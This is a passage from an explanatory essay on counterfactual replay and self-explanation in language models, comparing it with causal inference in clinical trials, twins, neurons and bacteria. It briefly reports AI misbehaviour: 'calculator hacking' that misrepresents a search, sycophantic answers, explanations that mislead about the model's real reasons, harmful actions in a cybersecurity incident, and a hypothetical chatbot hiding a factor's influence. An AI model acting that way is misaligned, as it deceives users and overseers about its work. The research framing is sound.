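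Replacement actions can't contain free text, because a diagnosing model could otherwise use it to pass instructions to the agent. On 62 failed runs, the highest average score among 13 diagnosing models was 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. When Canale and Soulis made one strong model always act at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. They cite Naagarajan and Streif's earlier finding that always naming the last step matches the human or model labels in 67 to 96 per cent of cases on existing tests. Agreement with labels is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis has found a step worth changing.

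Replacing an action can repair a run even if the original mistake came earlier. For example, if an agent refunds too little, replacing a later action with one that pays the rest repairs the run.

In this design the shop is replayed and the agent resampled, so the score answers an intervention question about the agent's next moves. It still says a good deal about the individual failures, because of how Canale and Soulis selected them. They kept only failed runs in which the agent, restarted at its first irreversible action, succeeded at most once in five attempts. The average was 3.5 per cent. Suppose an agent succeeds 4 per cent of the time from some step with its original action and 80 per cent with a replacement. Whatever sampler it uses, the chance that the replacement would have rescued a run that failed is between 79 and 83 per cent:

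```
lowest:    (0.80 − 0.04) / 0.96  ≈  0.79
highest:    0.80 / 0.96          ≈  0.83
```

If the original action had led to success 40 per cent of the time, the range would run from 67 to 100 per cent. Selecting stubborn failures thus makes the original noise nearly irrelevant. But the selection excludes failures that came from an unlucky draw, and for those a developer would need the original noise. (Five continuations are also too few to measure the rates for a single run with much precision.)

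### Blame when every later step is resampled

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes several ways to change a step, including forcing a chosen action. To find the step responsible for a bad outcome, the method keeps the steps before some point, lets the agent decide again from there instead of forcing an action, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. This is a problem when the agent's later choices are also random.

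Suppose a failed run has three steps, only the second affects the outcome, and the agent gets that step wrong half the time. Resampling from either the first or the second step onwards gives the agent another chance at the second step, so the failure returns in only half of the runs. This makes the first step appear to matter even though it doesn't. Resampling from the third step changes nothing. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which resampling still has a clear effect, which here is the second.

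Replaying the later steps with their original noise would avoid the problem more directly. The agent could make a different choice at the first step, but it would still make the same mistake at the second unless the new choice changed the probabilities there. Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect calls for shared random numbers, which are hard to use once the contexts diverge. Shah tested the rule on small artificial models with a known cause of failure. For agents, the tests used simulated tools that give repeatable results. The method does not cover real tools with side effects, such as one that sends payments.

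### Snapshots that leave out the world's random numbers

A saved state may look complete but lack something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested for this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference between the runs had to come from the environment. At 24 points they saved a snapshot, let the script continue, then restored the snapshot in a new process with the original random seed.

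Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The researchers would expect about as many differences from unrelated random numbers. The snapshot didn't include the random number generator's position, so each copy started the generator again from the beginning. Restarting the generator in the middle of the answer about the colour blue causes the same error. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the generator's position, every copy matched the original run.

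Comparing restored copies with each other would never have revealed the fault. Investigators need to compare them with the original run, as they do when a server's arithmetic can vary. The final score couldn't reveal the fault either, because the script retried each failed tool and ended with the same score every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who attributes a failure to report how closely an unaltered restored run matched the original. They found no earlier method that had measured this in the form its claims required.

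Changing what an agent reads is different from changing what happened. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file at step 10 and fails at step 30. A researcher restores the state from just before step 30 and edits the log to remove the deletion. The file is still missing, and the agent may now fail because its context doesn't match the folder. The edited run shows how the agent reacts to the edited log in the damaged folder. To learn what would have happened without the deletion, the researcher has to restart from before step 10.

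### Rerunning real conversations

In a conversation, the outside world includes the user. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies in a finished conversation and then feeds the model the user's later messages exactly as recorded. For example, if the original reply recommended a painkiller, the user might have asked, "How many should I take?" That question no longer fits if the new reply recommends seeing a doctor. The method can measure how a reply affects the model's later replies when the user's words stay fixed, which is a direct effect like that of sex on income in the census records. It can't show how the conversation would have gone with the new reply, because the user might have responded differently.

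Developers can avoid predicting the user by regenerating only one reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. They take conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model answer. This is resampling, because the weights are different and the noise is fresh. Resampling suits their purpose because the aim is a rate across contexts like these, not what would have happened to a particular user.

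Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Among types of disallowed content that became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, their method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts were right in 7. The method's forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

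To find the source of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. This kept the model and the kind of conversation the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in rates could be attributed to the test environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

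Tools make the environment harder to reproduce. An unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems during a safety test, because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tool results in a separate experiment, which used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. The simulator had access to the original log, a copy of the code from the right moment, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. If the new model repeated an action, the simulator could return the recorded result, and if a service had been down in the original run, it could keep the service down. It thus used information from the log about the world on that occasion, as Farzaneh and colleagues do when they infer U_Z.

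Another language model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of them. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent. But a realistic result can still be wrong. If the new model runs a test that nobody ran before, "passed" and "failed" may look equally believable, and the rest of the run depends on which one the simulator writes. Running the test in the copied code would show which is right, but the copied code can't show how a colleague would answer a question or what a live price would be.

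After a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the same scenario. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates the company considers concerning. These results are evidence of how the newer models behave in such a scenario, but they can't establish what Mythos 5 would have done in the original run under different instructions. Establishing that would require the model's weights, the random numbers used in that run, and knowledge of how the systems it acted on would have responded.

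## Asking the model what it would have said

Asking the model what it would have said is much easier than rerunning it on an altered case. Suppose a bank's chatbot turns down a loan application from a 70-year-old, and a clerk asks whether it would have done the same if the applicant had been 40. The chatbot says it would have, because only the income mattered.

That answer is one more output, written token by token from a context that now includes the clerk's question. The software doesn't run the altered application before the model answers, so the answer is only a prediction. The clerk can test it like this:

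1. Record the original decision.
2. Ask the model what it would have decided had the age been different, and record the statement.
3. Submit the altered application in a new context, without the earlier conversation.
4. Compare the new decision with the statement.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a very small version of this test, in which a model predicts the first, second or third word of its own answer at temperature zero. Models do badly on larger questions without special training. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' "overwhelming failure" to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual state. It proposes letting the model send the altered prompt to itself as a separate request, so that it can report the result of an experiment instead of guessing it.

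### Predicting answers from an explanation

Many explanations imply something about cases they don't mention. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to altered questions. The idea is older than chatbots, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to measure it for free-text explanations. In the paper's example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader.

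Suppose someone writes ten altered questions to test the eagle explanation. Two are about submarines, which the explanation implies nothing about, so they don't count. The model answers six of the other eight as the explanation would lead a reader to expect, so the explanation's precision is 75 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so an explanation's being convincing is not evidence that it is accurate.

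Precision can also look high because a reader could have guessed many of the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have readers predict each altered answer with and without the explanation, and calculate

```
normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If a reader correctly predicts 70 of 100 altered answers without the explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent.

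The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The readers were five language models, some of them among the 18. Most pairs came from real records, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, but 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

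The score also depends on the reader and the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports an experiment with two language models as readers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker reader and about 15 for the stronger one, which could already predict more answers without help. The two readers also gained most from different kinds of altered question.

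### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that pass such tests. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the chain of thought as the explanation. Their method has five steps:

1. Pair each question with an altered version.
2. Let the model answer both.
3. Have another language model read the original answer and its chain of thought, then predict the altered answer.
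4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain of thought, up to ten times, until the reader gets it right.
5. Train the model to write more chains like those that passed and fewer like those that failed, then repeat from step 2.

The altered questions are of two kinds. In the first, the original question contains a hint, as in the studies of hints in exam questions, and the altered version leaves it out. The reader then has to work out whether the hint changed the answer. In the second, a language model writes a related question, for example one that asks for the least of something instead of the most.

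Training worked well with hints. Before training, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b revealed the hint's influence in 12 per cent of the answers that the hint had changed. After training, it did so in 87 per cent. False alarms stayed below 3 per cent, so the model hadn't just learned to report the hint's influence every time.

In one test question, the user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that it would normally answer yes, but wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave in to the user, but a reader could now tell what it would have answered without the suggestion.

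For related questions, training improved the reader's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations.

Hints *against* an option were also difficult. Hase and Potts scored this test by multiplying the share of hint-driven answers that the reader identified by the share of other answers it did not blame on the hint, then taking the square root. A reader that blames the hint every time therefore scores zero. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34 to 72 per cent with hints towards an option, but only from 53 to 57 per cent with hints against one.

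### Edits that should change the answer

Researchers can also ask the model to edit the input in a way that it predicts would change its answer. The edited input is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) did this with film reviews, asking for the fewest edits that would reverse the sentiment.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven models on six datasets. In one problem, a Llama model correctly calculated the weight of a box of sweets as 16 pounds. They asked the model to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new context, it answered 26.

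An edit is valid if it produces the intended answer. The percentages of valid edits for the four largest models, at temperature zero, were:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral Small 24B | DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94 | 99 | 98 | 92 |
| Predicting income | 67 | 100 | 53 | 34 |
| Maths | 13 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Maths, with the earlier conversation still in context | 61 | 85 | 86 | 54 |

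The last row shows why the test needs a new context. If the conversation is still in its context, the model can read the target number and may repeat it.

The other rows don't measure self-knowledge alone. A model could fail on the maths problems because it is bad at arithmetic, or succeed on the film reviews by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which would change almost any reader's verdict. Valid edits to the film reviews were also large, with an average edit distance of 42 to 72 per cent for these four models, compared with 5 to 14 per cent for the income profiles.

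Asking a model for the smallest edit that would change its answer is a harder test, because the model has to identify where the change happens. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measures this with cases that have only two to four features. For example, a model had to predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran the model on all 1,920 combinations to find the smallest edit that would change each answer.

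When researchers asked seven models for any edit that would change the answer, an average of 97 per cent of the edits to the income cases were valid. But most were much larger than necessary. To make itself predict a high house price, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house available in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit instead, the average for the income cases fell to 36 per cent, because the models usually changed too little. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest edit 3 per cent of the time without that instruction and 15 per cent with it.

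In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the model's answer ranged from 3 to 97 per cent, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the models to name the important words first usually made the edits smaller, but didn't consistently make them more likely to change the answer.

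By contrast, the 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably explain the difference. A larger model may be better at rewriting a review to make it clearly positive, yet still be unable to identify the smallest change needed.

### When the altered answer is partly chance

All these tests compare a statement with what the model does next. At a positive temperature, a single altered run is one sample, so a mismatch may be due to chance. Suppose a model would refuse an altered request 80 per cent of the time, and it predicts that it would have refused. That is the best possible yes-or-no prediction, but a single altered run will contradict it, and match the opposite prediction, 20 per cent of the time.

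Proposed edits can also appear to work by chance, because the model sampled its original answer. If a model approves a loan 60 per cent of the time whatever the applicant's age, and it approved this applicant, then changing the age will seem to reverse the decision in 40 per cent of tests. Repeating the unedited prompt would show that the decision varies even when the age stays the same.

Beckers points out that the method of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues is sound only for deterministic models. Most of the experiments above avoid the problem by using temperature zero or an equivalent setting, but many users get sampled answers.

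Chance doesn't explain most of the failures, though. In the 2025 study, Mayne and colleagues repeated the income predictions of one Llama model at temperature 1, with 50 different wordings of the prompt. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4 per cent failed every time. In the 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues calculated how well a reader could do by always predicting the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 77.8 per cent, while its explanations achieved 35.6 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for about 22 of the 64 points by which the explanations fell short of a perfect score.

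With enough fresh runs, researchers can score a stated probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* asks models for such probabilities, including how likely they would be to choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. Suppose a model predicts that it would choose A with probability 0.7, and the true rate is 0.65. One common score is the squared difference between the prediction and each outcome, counting A as 1 and B as 0:

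```
average penalty:          0.65 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.35 × (0 − 0.7)²    = 0.2300
lowest possible penalty:  0.65 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.35 × (0 − 0.65)²  = 0.2275
```

Sampling randomness sets a minimum penalty that no prediction can avoid. Only the remaining 0.0025, the square of the 0.05 error, counts against the model's self-knowledge. Detecting an error this small would take many runs, because the standard error is still about 0.05 after 100.

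Scoring a prediction against a replay tests a different claim from scoring it against fresh runs. In the toy example about colours, the other wording would give "purple" with probability 0.3 under fresh noise, but never under the noise from the run that produced "blue". A model that predicted "purple" with probability 0.3 would therefore be right about fresh runs but wrong about what it would have said in that run.

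Replaying that run with its recorded random number gives "green", but the model could not have determined this, because the sampler's random numbers never enter its context. Even a perfect prediction based on its token probabilities and the sampler's design would have given "green" a probability of only 0.6. A mismatch with one replay is therefore weak evidence of poor self-knowledge. A fair test would compare the model's predictions with replays of many runs that had all produced "blue".

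Beckers proposes judging a model's self-reports against fresh runs. That seems right for a statement about how the model generally behaves. If the question is what one recorded run would have produced, the right standard is a replay of that run, but then we can get the answer from the replay without asking the model.

### Cases that nobody has run

Accurate self-prediction would be most useful for cases that nobody has run. A replay shows the effect of one chosen change, while the statement "age never affects my loan decisions" covers every application. A model might also predict what it would do in a situation too dangerous or expensive to set up. Even unreliable predictions could save time. For example, if a model named the sentence in a long prompt that probably changed its answer, investigators could test that sentence first.

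Accuracy on tested cases doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. If a model correctly predicts its decisions on all 300 altered loan applications in a test, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent for applications drawn in the same way, but it could be much higher for other kinds. Untested cases are often rare or dangerous, so they are likely to differ from the tested ones. In the training by Hase and Potts, improvements with hints towards an option barely carried over to hints against one, and they saw no transfer between hints and related questions.

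A model can also predict itself well by describing how language models usually behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their own behaviour and that of other models. The predictions fitted the model that made them (0.27) only slightly better than they fitted other models (0.25). If a model predicts itself from how language models usually behave, we would expect its predictions to fail where its behaviour is unusual, which may be exactly where people need them.

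Some evidence suggests that models have more specific self-knowledge. In the 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped readers more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, depending on the model family. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes an objection to earlier results of this kind: models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself.

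*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which generic guesses are useless. Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between products such as condos, using randomly chosen weights for each product's features. The models' reports of those weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training guessed no better than chance.

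Even this doesn't show that the models were observing how they made their choices. Training could have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences. Later training might then change the choices but not the description, so a model that had passed the test could describe its new choices wrongly.

A model may also have an incentive to mislead. The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues used tasks in which models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, so it leaves open whether explanations would be as accurate when models do have one. For example, a bank's chatbot might describe its ordinary loan decisions accurately but hide the influence of age if its training had penalised it for admitting to such factors.

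## How this access compares with experiments on people, animals and bacteria

A bank that doubts its chatbot's statement about how age affected a decision can resubmit the application with a different age and compare the results. If a human loan officer says she would have approved the same applicant at 40, the bank can't repeat her original decision with only the age changed. Showing her the altered form now isn't a reliable test, because she remembers the original and has a good idea of what the bank is looking for. Sending altered forms to a hundred other officers would show how age affects loan officers on average, but not whether it affected her decision.

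This is the fundamental problem of causal inference again. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the problem its name. He writes Y_t(u) for the outcome that unit u would have with a treatment and Y_c(u) for the outcome it would have with the alternative, called the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

```
effect on u  =  Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)
```

Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome under both treatments. In Holland's example, a fourth-grade child spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then takes a test. The score the child would have got on the other programme remains unknown. Repeating the year on that programme wouldn't reveal it, because the child would be older and would already have learned the arithmetic.

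### Two ways round the problem

Holland's statistical solution gives up on the single child and estimates an average. If a school assigns children to the two programmes at random, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates the average effect:

```
average effect  =  E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)
```

An official choosing one programme for a whole state needs the average effect. A parent may find it useless because it can combine gains in some cases with losses in others, as can the average effect of "please" on refusals. Researchers can look for such differences by estimating the effect separately for groups of children, but the groups can have the same average effect even when the effect varies among the children within them.

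Holland's "scientific solution" uses assumptions to infer the effect on a single unit. One version tries both conditions on the same unit in turn. It assumes *temporal stability*, meaning that the response doesn't depend on when the trial takes place, and *causal transience*, meaning that the first trial doesn't change the unit enough to affect the second. Another version uses two units and assumes *unit homogeneity*, meaning that both would respond the same way to the same condition.

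People make these assumptions whenever they test a light switch. They flick it, the light comes on, and they conclude that it would otherwise have stayed off. They would be less sure if the light had been flickering by itself all evening. Holland stresses that such assumptions can't be tested. A scientist who has studied a laboratory instrument for years may have excellent reason to think it would have given yesterday's reading again today, but can never be certain.

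### One patient, several months

In a crossover trial, each patient receives both treatments, one after the other. A single-patient (N-of-1) trial repeats the crossover several times in one person, who serves as their own control group, as *Comparison of Bayesian Networks, G-estimation and linear models* explains.

*Therapeutic efficacy and immunoregulatory effect of Qiangji Jianli Capsule* is the plan for a series of such trials in people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Each patient goes through three cycles, each with four weeks on the capsule and four on a placebo, in random order. With a week's break between treatment periods, the trial takes 29 weeks.

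The breaks are meant to make causal transience more plausible. If a drug is still working when the placebo starts, the placebo looks better than it is, an effect called carry-over. A washout period lets the drug leave the body first. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* notes that a washout can make a trial too long, or be unsafe for a patient who needs treatment. Researchers can instead ignore the measurements from the start of each period, but then they have to assume how long the carry-over lasts, which they can't test.

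The random order deals with failures of temporal stability. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* warns that a trend unrelated to the treatment can produce a false result. Suppose a patient improves by one point every treatment period whatever she takes. If the placebo always came first, the capsule would seem to add a point. With a random order, the trend is as likely to count against the capsule as for it, although it can't cancel out completely over three cycles. Chance can also produce a false result. If the capsule does nothing and either month in a cycle is equally likely to be the better one, the capsule month will still be better in all three cycles one time in eight.

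Even a perfect single-patient trial measures only a pill's average effect on that patient. It can't distinguish a pill that does nothing from one that prevents some headaches and causes equally many others, just as fresh runs couldn't show which of a chatbot's refusals a rewording would have reversed. The trial is like resampling a language model, because the person stays the same while conditions vary by chance from day to day.

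### Twins

Identical twins offer a version of unit homogeneity. A school could give one twin the new arithmetic programme and the other the standard one. If they scored 72 and 65, the 7-point difference would be the new programme's effect on the first twin, if she would also have scored 65 after the standard programme.

Identical twins share nearly all their genes and often a home, so one twin's score is a better guide than an unrelated child's to what the other twin would have scored on the other programme. But one twin may have slept badly before the test or sat next to a better pupil all year. The school could check that the twins had equal scores beforehand, which would make it more plausible that they would score the same on the same programme but wouldn't prove it. If researchers used many pairs of twins and tossed a coin to decide who got which programme, they would again be estimating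 an average, though more precisely than with unrelated children.

### The same film, shown again to the same neurons

Neuroscientists can repeat a stimulus far more exactly than a school can repeat a year. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* analyses recordings from 154 neurons in 14 anaesthetised cats that were repeatedly shown short films of natural scenes. The same neuron often responded differently to the same film. One measure compares a neuron's single responses with its average response, and lower values mean closer agreement. It was 0.31 for one neuron and 0.87 for another.

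The variation seems to come largely from within the cortex, the outer part of the brain. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* reports that signals reaching the visual cortex from deeper in the brain vary much less than the cortex's own responses, and that earlier researchers had linked the variation to spontaneous changes in the cortex's state. The variance of a neuron's response is roughly proportional to its mean, and often close to equal to it, as in a Poisson process (events occurring independently at a steady rate). A neuron that fires nine times on average would then have a standard deviation of three.

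When an animal sweeps its whiskers over a surface, no two sweeps are quite alike, so a neuron's response could vary because the touch did. In *Neuronal Encoding of Texture in the Whisker Sensory Pathway*, researchers separated this from variation arising in the brain by playing back one recorded sequence of four sweeps 100 times for each texture. Any variation that remained had to come from the brain.

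This resembles sending one prompt to a language model 100 times at a positive temperature. The researchers control the input completely and can measure how much the response varies. But they can't restore the cortex to its state on the fiftieth trial, so they can't show how the neuron would have responded to a different texture on that trial.

### Bacteria revived from the freezer

A frozen culture is the nearest thing in biology to a saved state. In February 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single genotype. Fox and Lenski (2015), in *From Here to Eternity*, explain that researchers move 1 per cent of each culture into fresh liquid every day, and freeze the remainder every 75 days, or 500 generations. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can restart a population from any of these points.

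The liquid contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a much larger amount of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the populations used the citrate, and then one began to. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, asked whether this took one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations in that population had made the change more likely.

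They restarted the population from many points in its past. If a single rare mutation was enough, the starting point shouldn't matter. If the population's history was important, citrate use should evolve more often from later starting points. They ran three experiments:

| | Populations or cultures | Number that evolved citrate use | Earliest successful starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | generation 30,500 |
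| Cells left on citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | generation 32,000 |
| Larger cultures left on citrate plates for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | generation 20,000 |

In the first experiment, citrate use evolved in 4 of the 30 populations that started from generation 30,500 or later and in none of the 42 that started earlier. The third experiment was less clear by itself, but if the starting point made no difference, the combined results of all three would lean this strongly towards later starting points less than once in 10,000 times. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one earlier mutation had made citrate use easier to evolve.

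The researchers call these experiments replays, but in the terms used here they are resampling. Each restarted population has the original genes and food, and its new mutations are random. Bogdan and colleagues used a similar design on chains of thought. In both cases, researchers learn how the chance of an outcome changes as more of the history is fixed. Geneticists can put a chosen mutation into a cell, but the bacterial experiments can't show, for example, whether this population would have evolved citrate use if it had spent one week at a lower temperature and otherwise had the same luck, because nobody can make billions of cells repeat all their copying errors.

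*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) also describes an unplanned restart. When the culture first turned cloudy in January 2003, researchers suspected contamination, threw it out and restarted from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. The new culture turned cloudy within three weeks. This was unsurprising because about 1 per cent of the cells in the frozen sample could already use citrate. Restarting from a saved state can therefore make an outcome look inevitable when the decisive event happened before the save.

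The choice of ancestor limits the conclusion too. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene, and that all 12 populations would probably have started using citrate quickly if he had chosen the common strain K12. If they are right, the replays still show that history mattered for descendants of this strain, but they would be weaker evidence about *E. coli* in general, just as many runs from one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years only one population in the experiment had started using citrate.

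### A second run of a language model

Beckers opens his paper on language models with Holland's problem. Someone who has asked a chatbot for its favourite colour cannot go back in time and ask for its favourite food instead. They can only ask about food on another occasion.

Holland's assumptions help show what a second run requires. Fixed weights provide most of the temporal stability, since the network is the same on Friday as it was on Monday. Clearing the context provides causal transience. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so once the earlier conversation is gone from the context, no trace of it remains in the network and no washout is needed. Two machines with copies of the same weights can also run the two prompts at the same time, which provides unit homogeneity without the need for twins.

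Rerunning the model already offers more than a single-patient trial can, but with fresh random numbers it only produces a new sample. If the original random numbers were recorded, someone can run the other prompt with the same ones. These numbers correspond to the state of the cat's cortex or the copying errors of the bacteria, which biologists have to leave to chance.

Holland's warning about untestable assumptions also applies less strongly here. A researcher can run the original prompt, then the altered one, then the original again. If the third output matches the first word for word, the altered run had no lasting effect on the model's response to the original prompt. A doctor who tries the same sequence on a patient learns less, because the patient's health may have changed and then returned to its earlier state by coincidence. The match doesn't show that repeating the *altered* run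 would give the same output, but engineers can inspect the code to see what the output depends on, which they can't do with a patient.

### Whether a copied run is the same unit

Strictly speaking, the second run takes place on a different occasion from the first. Suppose a chatbot answered "blue" at two o'clock, and at three o'clock someone replays the run with different wording and the recorded noise and gets "green". Nobody has observed what the chatbot would have written at two o'clock with the new wording.

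The inference from three o'clock to two o'clock could be wrong only if something that affects the output differed between the two times. That might be the date, if the hidden instructions include it, a seed taken from the clock, the mix of other requests on the server, or a fault in a memory chip. Each of these is an input that the replay failed to copy, and copying it would remove the problem. The equations for token generation have no variable for the occasion itself, so time can affect the output only by changing the context, the weights, the noise or the arithmetic. If all of those are the same, the later run gives the output that the earlier one would have given, just as working out 7 × 8 on Wednesday shows what the answer would have been on Tuesday.

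Two runs of a deterministic computation with identical inputs must produce the same output, so unit homogeneity holds exactly. A replay is therefore as informative as the original run would have been, and it makes no practical difference whether the replay counts as the same unit or a new one. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a patient might be nearly as useful to a doctor, but nobody can make one.

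Holland's problem therefore remains in a weaker form. One outcome is still unobserved, and the conclusion depends on having a complete list of inputs, which outside users of a commercial service rarely have.

### Carry-over in deployed chatbots

Some chatbots save notes from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones, which brings back the problem that washout periods address. Suppose a researcher asks a medical question with the sentence "I am a nurse" and then asks it again without the sentence. If the chatbot has saved a note that the user is a nurse, the model has that information both times. The sentence will seem to have no effect even if the model's answer depends heavily on the information.

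This carry-over is easier to deal with than a drug's because it reaches the network as text. A developer with the full context can find the note and delete it, and an outside user can switch the memory off or open a new account for each run. Replaying a run that had notes in its context requires restoring those notes as they were, even if the software has since rewritten them. Results that a server has stored from earlier requests can also carry over, as in the tests by Qin and colleagues.

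A change in the weights between two runs violates temporal stability. If a researcher tests one wording this week and another next week, and the company replaces the model in between, the comparison mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the new model, just as a treatment's effect is mixed with the recovery of a patient who was already improving. Anyone with a saved copy of the weights can avoid this. An outside user can only alternate the wordings in random order over a short period, as the doctors do, and settle for an average. If the company also trains new versions on users' conversations, the first trial may even help to cause the change, in which case causal transience fails too and clearing the context doesn't restore it.

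Experiments on people are also difficult because people often behave differently when they know they are being studied. An exact replay of a language model's run avoids this problem because the network receives the same input as before, with nothing to distinguish the replay from the original. An altered run can differ only because of the alteration and its effects, but the alteration may itself reveal the test. If investigators replace a sentence of a chatbot's hidden instructions with "[REMOVED FOR TESTING]", the model may refuse a request because of the label, not because the sentence is missing. The replay would correctly show what the run would have produced with the label in place, but the investigators wanted to know the effect of removing the sentence. It would be better to delete the sentence or replace it with an instruction that the operator might really have written.
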